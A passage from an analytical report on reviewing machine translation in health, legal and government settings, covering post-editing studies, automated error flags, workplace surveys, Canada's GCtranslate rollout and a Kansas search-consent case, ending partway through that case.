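A second translation from another system is more promising for such readers. Carpuat and colleagues cite several studies in which people understood a text better after comparing more than one system's output. If one version of a witness letter has "brother" and another has "cousin", the judge knows which word to ask a translator about. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence that a translation is correct, because language models tend to translate alike and may make the same mistake. When Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared four models' translations of the same leaflets, the average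 similarity in meaning was 0.946 out of 1.

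## How well specialists and automated checks find passages that need correction

A reviewer who knows the subject and reads both languages should catch far more errors than a doctor who cannot read the translation. But specialists overlook some errors, and they disagree about which translations are good enough to use. Hospitals that are short of reviewers would like software to pick out the texts that most need review.

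### Eight radiologists and 310 reports

At University Hospital Heidelberg, Seibold and colleagues had DeepL translate 310 German radiology reports from June and July 2025 into English. They left the doctors' abbreviations unchanged and gave DeepL no glossary. Half of the reports were shorter than about 136 words, and the longest had 1,529.

Eight radiologists compared the translations with the German, scored them from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and corrected any wording they thought was wrong. All eight read the same 30 reports, and each read another 35 alone, for a total of 520 evaluations. They rated the translation good or excellent in 65.2 per cent of evaluations and poor or unusable in 11.2 per cent.

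Some of the errors changed the diagnosis or the part of the body:

- *Mehrsklerosierung* means increased sclerosis, a hardening of tissue. DeepL translated it as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the brain and spinal cord.
- A joint between the bones of a toe or finger became the joint where a toe meets the foot.
- Changes in the brain's white matter became "medullary changes". German radiologists call white matter *Marklager*, and *Mark* on its own can mean marrow or medulla, which probably explains the mistake.

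A radiologist who read only the English might wonder why a report on a bone mentioned multiple sclerosis. The wrong joint would be much harder to spot, because either joint could be diseased.

The readers were radiologists, not translators, and they worked in German but were checking English. They rated their own English as good enough for professional use, but nobody tested it. Six of the eight were still training as specialists. Such readers are well placed to notice when a translation names the wrong joint, but they may have accepted odd English or changed wording that was already correct. The study could not count errors that all its readers overlooked, so it cannot show what share of the errors they found.

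Switching to another system would not remove the problem. The team examined errors from five representative systems on the 30 shared reports and repeatedly found wrong abbreviations, terms, anatomy and diagnoses. Errors about left and right, negation or follow-up also occurred, but less often.

### Agreement on scores and on corrections

The eight radiologists barely agreed on how good the translations were. Seibold and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the readers' disagreement with what chance would produce:

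alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and scores assigned at random give about 0. The radiologists' alpha was 0.078, so they disagreed about 92 per cent as much as they would have if their scores had been shuffled among the reports. Alpha tends to be low when most of the texts are similar in quality, which may partly explain this result. Readers also have different standards, and one may take off two points for clumsy English that another ignores.

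If a hospital released every translation that scored 4 or more, its release decisions would therefore depend heavily on who reviewed each translation.

When the researchers compared the radiologists' corrected versions of each report with one another, the average BLEU score was 83 out of 100. This is weak evidence that the radiologists agreed far more about what to correct, because they all started from the same DeepL text and left most of it alone, so their versions were bound to be similar. If two readers of a 136-word report changed nine scattered words between them and never changed the same word, their versions would still score about 83.

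There is better evidence that the corrections overlapped. The researchers list phrases that several readers changed independently, though often to different wording. They also trained software on corrections to the 280 reports that had a single reader, and it could partly predict which passages most readers would change in the other 30. This would not have worked if the readers had corrected words at random. So the study's main lesson for review, that corrections are more dependable than grades, is probably right, though the BLEU score exaggerates the difference. Hospitals should ask reviewers to mark and correct the text, and treat any overall grade as a rough impression.

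### Critical errors left by professional translators

The most direct way to measure what reviewers miss is to plant errors and count how many remain after review, but few studies of professional post-editing do this. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Twenty-four professional translators then post-edited the texts, half working in Italian and half in Dutch.

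Six of the translators worked without help. The other 18 saw highlights on suspect words. Software produced two of the three kinds of highlight, and the third marked words that other translators had changed earlier. The table shows the percentage of translators who corrected some of the planted errors, with the range across the three kinds of highlight.

| Planted error | No highlights | With highlights |
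|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 67 | 83 |
| Two numbers swapped | 17 | 33 to 67 |
| Missing negation | 50 | 33 to 50 |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 67 | 67 to 83 |
| Wrong name | 50 | 67 to 83 |
| Wrong acronym in one abstract | 0 | 33 |
| All 13 errors | 44 | 60 to 63 |

Without highlights, the translators left more than half of the critical errors uncorrected. Comparing the translation with the source should expose these kinds of error, such as a missing "not". Three of the four wrong acronyms were missed by all six translators.

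The task was somewhat harder than ordinary work because the translators had no glossary or spellchecker and were not medical specialists. Planted errors may also be harder to notice than a machine's own, which often come with other signs of trouble. Still, catching 44 per cent of errors is far below what most hospitals would expect of a professional check. In the invented example of the discharge sheet, review missed 20 per cent of errors, and patients acted on one error per 100 sheets. If review missed 56 per cent, they would act on 2.8 errors per 100 sheets.

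A second translator would reduce the share of missed errors from 56 per cent to about 42 per cent, if each translator had the same chance of catching a given error as the six did on average. The share would fall to 31 per cent if every error were equally hard to find, but some of these errors were easy to find and others almost invisible. For the acronyms, a different kind of check would work better, such as software that compares them with a list.

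The effect of the highlights is uncertain. One kind of software highlighted all 13 errors and the other only 62 per cent of them, yet the translators corrected 60 per cent of the errors in both cases. More than half of the translators who saw the third kind of highlights corrected an acronym that those highlights had not marked and that no translator corrected without highlights. Perhaps highlights made people more watchful, or perhaps those groups, with only three people per language, happened to have more careful translators. Most of the translators said that the highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

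### Subject experts compared with translators

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how language technology researchers and a group of translators, linguists and students corrected French drafts of abstracts from papers in the researchers' field. The drafts came from DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation, and the analysis covers 24 abstracts that both groups edited. A hospital may face a similar choice between a bilingual doctor and a professional translator.

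The published percentages include cases in which an editor improved wording that was already correct, so they understate how many machine errors survived. The figures below exclude those cases.

| What happened to the machine's errors | Subject experts | Translators' group |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected properly | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed, but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left unchanged | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |

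The experts also introduced 33 new errors and the translators' group 26, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These results are weak evidence for replacing translators with doctors. The translators' group had only four people, some of whom may not have been professional translators. The researchers had encouraged the experts to correct abstracts of their own papers, so many of them knew what the English was supposed to mean. In that respect they were more like the doctor who wrote "hold" checking a translation of those instructions than a colleague who reads Spanish. The experts' advantage was mainly in terminology. Omissions and over-literal translations were among their most common errors but not among those of the translators' group, which suggests that the two kinds of reviewer would work well together.

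Automatic scores barely reflected the improvement from post-editing. When people counted the errors and scored each text out of 100, the drafts averaged about 62, the translators' versions 78 and the experts' versions 87. The COMET score rose by less than one point for either group. A hospital that used COMET to decide whether post-editing was worth the money would probably stop paying for it.

### Fluent drafts, deadlines and tired reviewers

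Fluent drafts contain fewer errors, but old evidence suggests that those that remain may be harder to find. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019), 28 Japanese students corrected 68 per cent of the major errors in a neural translation of an English text about Steve Jobs. In an earlier experiment, similar students had corrected 77 per cent of the major errors in a clumsier translation of the same text by Google's older software.

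The students who had the fluent draft still produced the better text. Their draft started with ten major errors instead of 31, and about three remained at the end instead of seven. So a hospital should not choose worse software to keep its reviewers alert. But as the software improves, the hospital can't assume its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

Yamada compares the students with a professional standard of 85 per cent, taken from a study of English-to-Italian translation. This is much higher than the 44 per cent for planted errors, but it covers errors of every kind, and the post-editors in the Italian study were better at removing awkward language than wrong meanings. A high overall correction rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the dangerous errors have been corrected.

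In *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, Schaeffer (2022) tracked the eye movements of 30 European Commission translators and 30 students as they corrected single sentences with one error or none. An error affected how long participants first looked at a word, regardless of skill. Skill affected the time between seeing the word and starting to change it. This might mean that reviewers sometimes notice an error but decide not to correct it. The paper can't confirm this because it doesn't report how many errors participants missed.

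Hardly any research seems to have tested post-editors against a deadline or at the end of a long shift. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between a translator's speed and the improvement in quality, but their translators chose their own pace, so the study didn't test the effect of being hurried. Schaeffer's participants had no time limit, and Yamada's students had a week. The Heidelberg radiologists could pause whenever they liked, and the researchers limited their workload to avoid fatigue. All these participants worked in better conditions than a hospital translator with patients waiting to go home.

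A hospital could measure how many errors its own translators catch by planting errors in old, anonymised texts and mixing these texts into their ordinary work, some early in the shift and some late. The texts would need a tag that stops them from reaching a patient. To measure a catch rate of around 44 per cent to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need roughly 95 planted errors, and about twice as many to measure early and late work separately.

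### Whole-report flags in the Heidelberg study

Software could save reviewers a lot of time if it could identify which translations were safe to leave unreviewed. Seibold and colleagues tested whether it could, using the 30 reports that all eight radiologists had read. They counted a report as needing review if at least one reader had scored it 1 or 2, which was true of 18 reports.

Each method was measured by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a more worrying score to a randomly chosen report that needs review than to a randomly chosen one that does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect software would score 1.

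The methods for whole reports scored between 0.51 and 0.65, and none was reliably better than chance. They included BLEU, a COMET score that needs no reference translation, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, which graded each translation against the German. BLEU would be useless for this purpose even with a higher score, because it needs a corrected translation for comparison, which a hospital has only after the review.

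The software may not be the only cause of the poor results. The radiologists gave a score of 1 or 2 in 11.2 per cent of all evaluations. If they had given these scores at random, 61 per cent of reports with eight readers would have received at least one. The actual figure was 18 out of 30, or 60 per cent. So the reports that met the cautious definition may have been little more than those that happened to get a strict reader, which no software could predict from the text.

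When the researchers required low scores from at least two readers, eight reports counted as needing review. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached an AUC of 0.79 and GPT-5.1 0.77, while the conventional scores still did badly. With so few reports, the true figures could be anywhere from about 0.6 to above 0.9. The result is promising for language models, but a hospital could not safely rely on it.

### Flags for single passages

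The researchers also built software to mark passages that may need correction. It divides a report into overlapping pieces of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates how likely a radiologist would be to change each piece. They trained it on the corrections to the 280 reports with one reader and on artificial errors, such as swapping left and right or changing a number. Its AUC was 0.731 for passages that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed.

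This result is not directly comparable with the 0.51 to 0.65 for whole reports, because changes that six people make independently are easier to predict than one person's low score. A change does not always indicate a dangerous error, since the radiologists could correct style as well as meaning. But a marked passage is more useful to a reviewer than a flag on a whole report, because it shows where to look.

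The next table shows the workload implied by these figures. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated as if the software's scores for faulty and sound texts followed bell curves of equal width.

| AUC | Faulty items flagged, if the software flags 30% of sound ones | Sound items flagged, if the software must flag 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 31% | 95% |
| 0.65 | 51% | 86% |
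| 0.731 | 64% | 78% |
| 0.79 | 73% | 69% |

At a score of 0.65, a hospital that reviewed only flagged reports would either miss about half of the faulty ones or have to read nearly all reports. Even at 0.731, a reviewer would have to check more than three-quarters of the sound passages to see 95 per cent of the faulty ones. The Heidelberg team therefore describes its software as a way to set priorities for a human reviewer, and says it still needs testing in real clinical work.

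### Language models that look for critical errors

Other researchers train software to detect only errors that change the meaning. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) used language models to label English-to-German translations as sound or critically wrong. They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

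Their best model was GPT-4o-mini after extra training on about 170,000 labelled translations. It scored 0.92 and 0.94 on two of the test sets but only 0.51 on the third, WMT-21, which has subtler errors. The set with the 0.94 score includes errors that researchers made on purpose, and these tend to be more obvious.

The error "Keep taking the medicine" is more like the subtle errors, so 0.51 is probably the better guide for a hospital. The model's results on that set would be consistent with finding about 65 per cent of the critical errors, with about a third of its warnings false. Current models would probably do better than these older ones. Comparable tests on medical or legal translations are hard to find.

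The wording of the prompts also matters. Some prompts in this study told the model to rate a translation as sound when it was uncertain, but a hospital would want it to flag those translations.

Language models also have trouble judging whether the passages they flag contain errors. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on clinical notes in three languages, rather than on translations. Each note had one version with an error and one without. Models that reported errors too readily usually identified the right sentence in the faulty version, but also reported an error in the correct one. Ordinary tests can hide this problem because a model that flags everything will find every error.

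The same model could flag too many correct translations in one language and miss too many errors in another. A hospital that had tuned its software on Spanish would need to test it again before using it for Chinese.

A much simpler check is to flag rare words. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. Critical errors clustered around technical terms that rarely or never appear in other surviving Greek texts. In a previously untranslated book on drugs, 43 per cent of the translations were free of critical errors, compared with 87 per cent for a more general work with existing translations. Word frequencies are easy to compute, and this check would probably have flagged *Mehrsklerosierung*, but it would not have flagged "hold", one of the most common verbs in English.

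### Quality scores and success at a task

A translation can score high on quality and still mislead its reader. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) tested this with 360 short English texts, each about one person. Four language models translated them into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people in each translation.

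EuroLLM had the highest quality estimation scores in all three languages, but readers counted exactly one person in only 77 to 81 per cent of its translations. For Gemma 3, which scored slightly lower, the figure was 87 to 89 per cent. The usual mistake was to switch gender partway through, so that an architect who had been "she" became "he" and looked like someone else. In a witness statement, this could make readers think there was a second suspect. Some of these percentages may be too low, because speakers of some languages use masculine job titles for women.

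The researchers also had copies of a language model negotiate in the strategy game Diplomacy, with machine translation between two groups of players. Quality scores were only weakly related to how well the players coordinated. Needless remarks at the start of some translations, such as "Sure, here is the translation", were closely linked to low scores (a correlation of −0.93) but had almost no relationship with conflicts in the game (0.04). When a translation turned "disarmament" into "armament", the quality score hardly changed (0.08), but conflicts were more common (0.34).

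These correlations don't prove that the mistranslations caused the conflicts, and software players may react differently from people. The pattern is still a problem for selective review, because software that sorted translations by such a score would send the harmless remark to a reviewer but not "armament".

### Reviewing only the flagged texts

Selective review can fail twice, because the software may not flag a faulty text and the reviewer may not correct it after it has been flagged. The share of errors that the hospital corrects is therefore

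share corrected = share flagged × share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects

Suppose ten out of 100 discharge sheets contain a critical error, and the software has an AUC of 0.79, the best result for whole reports in Heidelberg. If it flags 30 per cent of the sound sheets, the reviewer receives 27 sound sheets and about seven faulty ones. With highlights, the reviewer might correct 60 per cent of the errors in the faulty sheets, or about four. A reviewer who read all 100 sheets without highlights and corrected 44 per cent of the errors would also correct about four, but would have to read about three times as many sheets. Reading all 100 with highlights would correct six.

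Selective review does better in this calculation than its critics might expect, but the assumptions favor it. The calculation uses the best AUC, which came from a test on only 30 reports, and assumes that the reviewer finds flagged errors as reliably as any others. At an AUC of 0.65, the hospital would correct only three of the ten errors. Unflagged errors are also likely to be the plausible ones, which patients are least likely to question.

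The US health rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts, with no exception for texts that software has cleared. A US hospital could therefore use automated flags to decide which discharge sheets to review first or which passages to read twice, but it could not skip reviewing the rest.

A hospital could reasonably try selective review for texts that the rule does not cover. It should always send a random sample of the unflagged texts to a reviewer too, because otherwise it could not learn what the software misses.

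## Surveys and workplace studies of how translation is used and reviewed

A rule that a translator must check machine output has no effect if staff translate a letter on their own phones and send it without telling anyone. This probably happens quite often in Britain.

### Public service staff in the UK

Vieira surveyed 2,520 people working in UK health care, social care, emergency services, law and policing. The Chartered Institute of Linguists published his preliminary report in October 2024. According to Wang's summary of the report in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (2025), at least 33 per cent of respondents had used machine translation at work. Most users opened a public website, and over half used personal devices. For 72 per cent of respondents, workplace training had never mentioned machine translation, and 15 per cent said their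 employer recommended it.

NHS guidance in England advises against using such websites. Many of these health workers were therefore either breaking the guidance or unaware of it. An employer that discourages the software but never discusses it in training is unlikely to find out what staff use it for.

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the 33 per cent figure by less than two percentage points either way. Self-reporting is a bigger source of uncertainty, because some people may not have wanted to admit to something their employer discourages. The figure also combines people who used the software once with people who use it every day, and it does not show how many translations a second person checked.

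Some of the written uses were high-stakes. A doctor used machine translation to write medication instructions. A trainee clinical psychologist used it for letters to patients in Vietnamese and Polish, though the trainee's only foreign language was some French. A legal secretary translated legal letters for clients, and a solicitor translated documents to build up evidence. Another respondent translated medical reports so the information could go into patients' NHS records. An error in those records could last for years, because a doctor who later reads them in English may not know that the information was machine-translated.

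Of the 828 respondents who had used machine translation, 21 mentioned getting someone's consent, although the survey did not ask about it. The number who got consent is surely higher, since most people would not think to mention it unprompted.

Users were generally very satisfied, and none described a catastrophe. This is limited reassurance because most of them did not speak the languages they were translating into and, like the museum visitors who did not speak Spanish, could be misled without noticing.

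In late 2024, Vieira himself tested machine translation into Portuguese on a passage about being "sectioned", which in British mental health law means being detained in hospital. Google Translate's version was about drying the patient, and DeepL's was about cutting the patient or dividing them into sections. GPT-4 did much better with a phrase meaning "involuntarily admitted to hospital". But Brazilian law distinguishes an involuntary admission, which a relative or another person requests, from a compulsory one, which a judge orders, so a Brazilian patient could misunderstand who had decided to detain them.

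In an earlier study by Vieira, a mental health advocate had relied on Google Translate to translate written information for patients. The advocate learned that the translations were almost unintelligible only when an interpreter happened to mention it.

One nurse in the survey used Google Translate mainly for rare medical terms, with patients whose English was good enough for the rest of the conversation. Rare terms are the ones the software is most likely to get wrong. Explaining the term in plain English first would be safer, and some of these patients would then not need a translation.

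### Wang's survey of news reports

Wang, a professor of interpreting and translation studies at the University of Leeds, also carried out a survey, but of news reports rather than people. Wang searched Google for coverage of machine translation in government legal and health services. Two of the reports make an odd contrast with the rules for immigration documents:

- In 2019 the BBC reported on a staff manual at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. It called pasting text into online tools "the most efficient approach" when vetting refugees, and let individual officers decide whether to ask for a human translator.
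- In 2023 the Guardian reported that the UK Home Office required refugees to answer a questionnaire of more than 50 questions in English. It recommended online translation tools to those who could not, and warned that their claims might be treated as withdrawn if they did not reply within 20 working days.

Both agencies want a signed translation when an applicant submits a foreign-language document, but the American officers could rely on unedited machine translation themselves, and the Home Office encouraged refugees to use it for their own answers on a form. A mistranslated answer would look like the refugee's own statement, and an official might later treat a different answer at interview as a sign of lying.

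News reports can show that such things happen but not how often, because journalists have little reason to cover a translation that worked. Some of Wang's examples are also only loosely related to translation software. For example, the BBC found that interpreting problems contributed to the deaths or serious brain injuries of at least 80 babies in England between 2018 and 2022, but that figure covers language help in general and does not show how many cases involved machine translation, if any.

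Wang concludes from news coverage of institutions that the general public is unaware of the risks, but such coverage cannot really show what the public knows. Wang also searched for guidelines on using machine translation, in March 2024 and again in May 2025, and reports a "glaring lack" of them. The search, for "AI machine translation guideline", evidently missed both the NHS guidance and the US health rule. A nurse who searched the same way might not have found them either.

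Language professionals seem more worried than the British users. In a separate survey that Wang cites, 76 per cent of language professionals in China were concerned about errors, and about 55 per cent about the difficulty of verifying the output. They have jobs to protect, which may affect their answers, but they can also read both the source text and the translation.

### Four translators in Finland

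The most useful workplace evidence on how long a review takes, which surveys don't measure, comes from Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*. They followed the four in-house translators of Western Uusimaa, a Finnish public body that must provide health and social services in both Finnish and Swedish.

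Between March and June 2024 the translators did their normal work, mostly from Finnish into Swedish. They translated half the segments (usually sentences) of each text from scratch and post-edited GPT-4's draft of the other half. They left out anything with sensitive or personal data, so the results apply to general material and may not hold for a letter about one patient's treatment.

Post-editing was 14 per cent faster on average, at 2.75 characters per second compared with 2.40, but results varied very widely between the four people.

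| Translator | Segments analysed | From scratch (characters per second) | Post-editing (characters per second) | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 555 | 2.4 | 2.3 | −2% |
| B | 207 | 1.7 | 2.1 | +28% |
| C | 102 | 3.5 | 7.2 | +102% |
| D | 44 | 2.2 | 2.6 | +18% |

Translator A produced 61 per cent of the segments and gained nothing, which pulls the average down. When the researchers gave each translator equal weight, the average gain rose to 37 per cent, but this depends heavily on translator C, as the other three averaged about 15 per cent. A manager could not use these figures to predict how much time a fifth translator would save.

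At the average speeds, a 2,000-character page takes about 12 minutes to post-edit and 14 minutes to translate. At a hypothetical rate of €40 an hour, the hospital saves about €1.20 a page. Brewster and colleagues found a much larger saving, more than half the time. The Finnish set-up may partly explain the difference. GPT-4 had no list of the organisation's terms, and the translators could neither see nor change its instructions. They complained of wrong or inconsistent terminology and of drafts that did not reflect the rest of the document.

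The timing method may also have left out some of the most careful work. The translation software did not record editing time, so the researchers estimated it from the gap between the time stamps of consecutive segments. They dropped gaps of more than 30 seconds per word, assuming the translator had stopped working, and lost many of the segments that a translator came back to later. But someone who spends six minutes researching one term in a ten-word sentence, or returns to a sentence after reading the next one, is doing what a good reviewer should. The researchers also dropped gaps of under half a second per word, which could have removed some drafts that were good enough to accept at a glance. In all, the comparison excluded half of the segments translated from scratch and 38 per cent of the post-edited ones.

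Translator C's speed is also hard to interpret because the study treated whatever a translator accepted as the standard of quality, and nobody independently counted the errors left in the finished texts. The speed could reflect excellent post-editing or too much trust in GPT-4.

In interviews with four translators, one thought GPT-4 sped up the work, one thought it slowed the work down, and two saw no overall difference. Three of the four wanted to keep using something like it. They found it helpful for long, repetitive texts and for making vaguely written Finnish clearer. The second use calls for some caution because the software may make a vague sentence clear only by picking one of its possible meanings.

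### Why an edit is not always an error

The translators accepted 141 of 1,261 Swedish segments (11 per cent) and 18 of 112 English ones (16 per cent) without changes. These figures do not show that GPT-4 got nearly nine in ten Swedish segments wrong.

The researchers measured the changes with a score called HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), which in its usual form is

HTER = 100 × (words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved) ÷ (words in the final version)

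Martikainen and colleagues reversed the scale, so 100 means no changes. Their score of 55 for Swedish means roughly 45 edits per 100 words, and their score of 46 for English means roughly 54.

The edit rate (HTER) is a poor measure of how dangerous a translation error is, as two invented Swedish examples show. Suppose GPT-4 writes *Vi bokar en ny tid* ("We will book a new appointment"), and the translator prefers *besök* ("visit") to *tid*. Swedish grammar then requires *ett nytt* instead of *en ny*, so one harmless preference changes three of the five words, giving an HTER of 60. Now suppose the draft tells a patient to take ibuprofen for back pain, and the translator restores a missing *inte* ("not"), giving *Ta inte ibuprofen mot ryggsmärtan*. This correction could prevent a serious bleed, but it is only one edit in five words, an HTER of 20.

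Translators also edit to match the organisation's usual terms or because the source was badly written. An unedited segment may still be wrong, because post-editors miss errors. The 11 per cent is therefore a fair measure of how often GPT-4 saved the translator all the typing, but it doesn't reliably measure accuracy.

The BLEU scores are also less encouraging than they look, because Martikainen and colleagues compared each draft with a corrected version of itself, which raises the score. The Swedish drafts averaged 43, and the researchers regard a score above 40 as high quality.

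### Canada's government translator

Canada's federal government works in English and French, and its Translation Bureau first used automatic translation in about 1977, for weather alerts. By 2025 many public servants were turning to free websites. A professional translation could take days or weeks, according to a Government of Canada talk. The Bureau responded by building GCtranslate, which it trained on eight billion words of its own material (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate*, 2025).

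GCtranslate started in the Bureau's own department in June 2025. About 800 people a day used it there, translating a total of a million words daily, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's staff slides, *GCtranslate*. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced its extension to the whole federal government that June. GCtranslate keeps its data in Canada and can handle some protected information, which removes much of the privacy risk of using a free website.

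The slides instruct staff to review every machine translation carefully. To decide whether they also need the Bureau, staff should ask whether an error could damage the government's reputation, lead to complaints or lawsuits, endanger health or safety, or violate the Official Languages Act. Examples of risky texts include laws, Cabinet papers, contracts and everything for public release. Texts suitable for the tool include informal emails, meeting invitations and minutes of internal meetings.

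Under the Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, dated 21 May 2026, departments should use GCtranslate by default for routine internal translation. For "high-impact" texts, such as those for ministers or the public, they must have a professional translator review the translation. For everything else, the notice strongly recommends a review but does not specify who should do it.

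Dividing texts mainly by audience is easy to apply, and it flags plain public notices that staff might wrongly consider too simple to need checking. It works less well for internal messages. An email telling a repair crew which power line is live is short, informal and internal, but an error in it could kill someone. A sender who considered the slides' question about health and safety would notice the risk, but one who looked only at the list of examples would see that informal emails are fine.

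The notice requires departments to confirm within 90 days that they have put it into effect, but not to report how many translations a professional reviewed. The government could therefore know that every department had the tool without knowing how well the review rule was working. Staff do get general warnings, and Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) told employees that the tool might produce errors.

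### The errors reported in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported that GCtranslate had made many errors in its first six months. Details of the errors and any government reply are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the errors were mostly clumsy French or included wrong meanings that affected someone.

The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* describes two well-known mistakes that a government presentation used to illustrate bad translation in general, so they should not be attributed to GCtranslate. A security sign asks English readers to put their keys and phones in a bin, but the French says *poubelle*, a rubbish bin. A road sign tells cyclists to ride in single file, but the French uses *fichier*, a file of documents.

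Even a full list of complaints would not give an error rate. GCtranslate had translated more than 300 million words by June 2026, according to iPhone in Canada's *Federal Government Expands GCtranslate AI Across All Departments* (2026). At a million words per working day, it would translate about 125 million in six months. If staff had, hypothetically, reported 1,000 errors in that time, the rate would be one per 125,000 words. No translator is that accurate, so the figure would mainly show that people seldom report errors.

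The slides report over 90 per cent user satisfaction, but this figure has the same weakness as the satisfaction reported in Vieira's survey. The rate of serious errors in a random sample would be a more useful figure for the Bureau to publish. The Government of Canada stated in 2025 that translators were evaluating the tool's output, so it may already have some of the data.

### The staff needed to review everything

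The union for federal translators, which represents about 800 translators, interpreters and terminologists, told Vachon (2026), in *Fédéral*, that more and more translation goes through AI without anyone revising it. Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the union, complained that departments use the tool as an excuse for lower quality and often expect hundreds of thousands of words within days.

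The union has an obvious interest in this argument. The Translation Bureau plans to shed 339 employees over five years by not replacing people who leave, according to Morrison (2026), in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau*. But Hersberger's point about deadlines is easy to check roughly. At the Finnish post-editing speed, and with six characters per word including the space, 200,000 words would take

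200,000 × 6 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 436,000 seconds, or about 121 hours

To finish in three days, a department would need about six translators working seven hours a day on nothing else. They would also have to agree on terminology, because six people working separately might translate the same title in several ways.

By the same calculation, post-editing all 300 million words would take about 182,000 hours, or a year's work for about 120 translators if each edits for 1,500 hours. The estimate could be too high, because English-to-French drafts from a system trained on the Bureau's own texts may need less work than the Finnish ones, or too low, because the Finnish speed leaves out long pauses for research.

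This is a good reason not to review everything. An invitation to a staff lunch, for example, does not need a professional check. If a tenth of the words were in high-impact texts (also an invented share), about 12 translators could post-edit them, which the Bureau could probably manage even after the cuts. The union's complaint is therefore most serious if public texts are among those left unreviewed, which the notice does not allow. In Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*, Elizabeth Marshman, a translation scholar at the University of Ottawa, does not expect human language professionals to disappear soon, but warns that AI may cause safety problems where a text requires nuance.

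### Quick help in hospitals

Hospitals that use machine translation daily have published few measured results. Most of the medical evidence comes from translations that researchers made for a test. The Finnish study measured its translators' speed and edits but not patient outcomes.

Imperfect machine translation is easiest to justify when someone needs an answer immediately. A nurse who has to know whether a patient is allergic to penicillin may do better with a flawed translation now than an excellent one in an hour. The alternative may also be poor. Vieira found that poor interpreting and translation services were an important reason British staff turned to software. In *Lost in translation*, the columnist Newton Emerson (2026) argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

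The newspaper column's argument has some force, although the column doesn't count errors. Emergency departments are busy, and delays can be dangerous. But in one respect the software is easier to use there than in a patient's home. If a nurse types a question about the left arm and the patient holds out the right one, the nurse can see that something is wrong and ask again. Someone reading a discharge sheet alone that evening can't do this, and neither can a judge reading a year-old witness letter. Success at the bedside would therefore be a good reason to let nurses use the software for quick questions, but a much weaker reason to send patients home with unchecked translations.

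## Court decisions and reported incidents

Police officers use translation software to ask quick questions, and the answer can determine whether a search is legal. Courts then have to work out what the person being questioned read and how they understood it.

### The Kansas traffic stop

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting had him sit in the patrol car, typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop and let him read the Spanish on the screen.

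In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas accepted that the machine translation worked for some of the exchange. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora was going to Kansas City to see his uncle, and later that he was carrying $7,700 in cash. By his own account, Wolting then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed with two fingers to his eyes and then to the car. Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go" and told Wolting not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds (6 kg) of methamphetamine and cocaine.

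Police can search a car without a warrant if the driver agrees, but the government must prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". The defence argued that Cruz-Zamora had not understood the question. Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which became "Can I find the car" when translated back. *Buscar* means to look for something. Two professional interpreters testified that the Spanish was a literal translation but not what Wolting had meant to ask.

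The patrol car's camera recorded what Cruz-Zamora said, but nobody kept the questions Wolting typed or the translations on the screen, so even this Spanish is a reconstruction. The software could have produced different Spanish that night, especially if Wolting typed "your car".

The transcript also makes the "yes" hard to interpret. Just before it, Cruz-Zamora said something in Spanish about being "in front of the car because I'm going to look for it", and then asked *¿Cómo?* ("How?" or "What do you mean?"). Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora said, "Ah, okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Cruz-Zamora sometimes read the translations aloud. If he was reading one when he mentioned the car, Wolting's first message may have been an instruction about where to stand, and the "yes" may have meant only that he would do as he was told.

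One of the interpreters counted nine occasions during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. He stood by the road during the search without protesting, but testified that he had not known he had a choice. Judge Carlos Murguia found that the government had not proved consent.

Courts exclude evidence from illegal searches mainly to deter police misconduct, so they make an exception when an officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The prosecutors argued that the mistake was Google's, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish could not check a human interpreter's work either.

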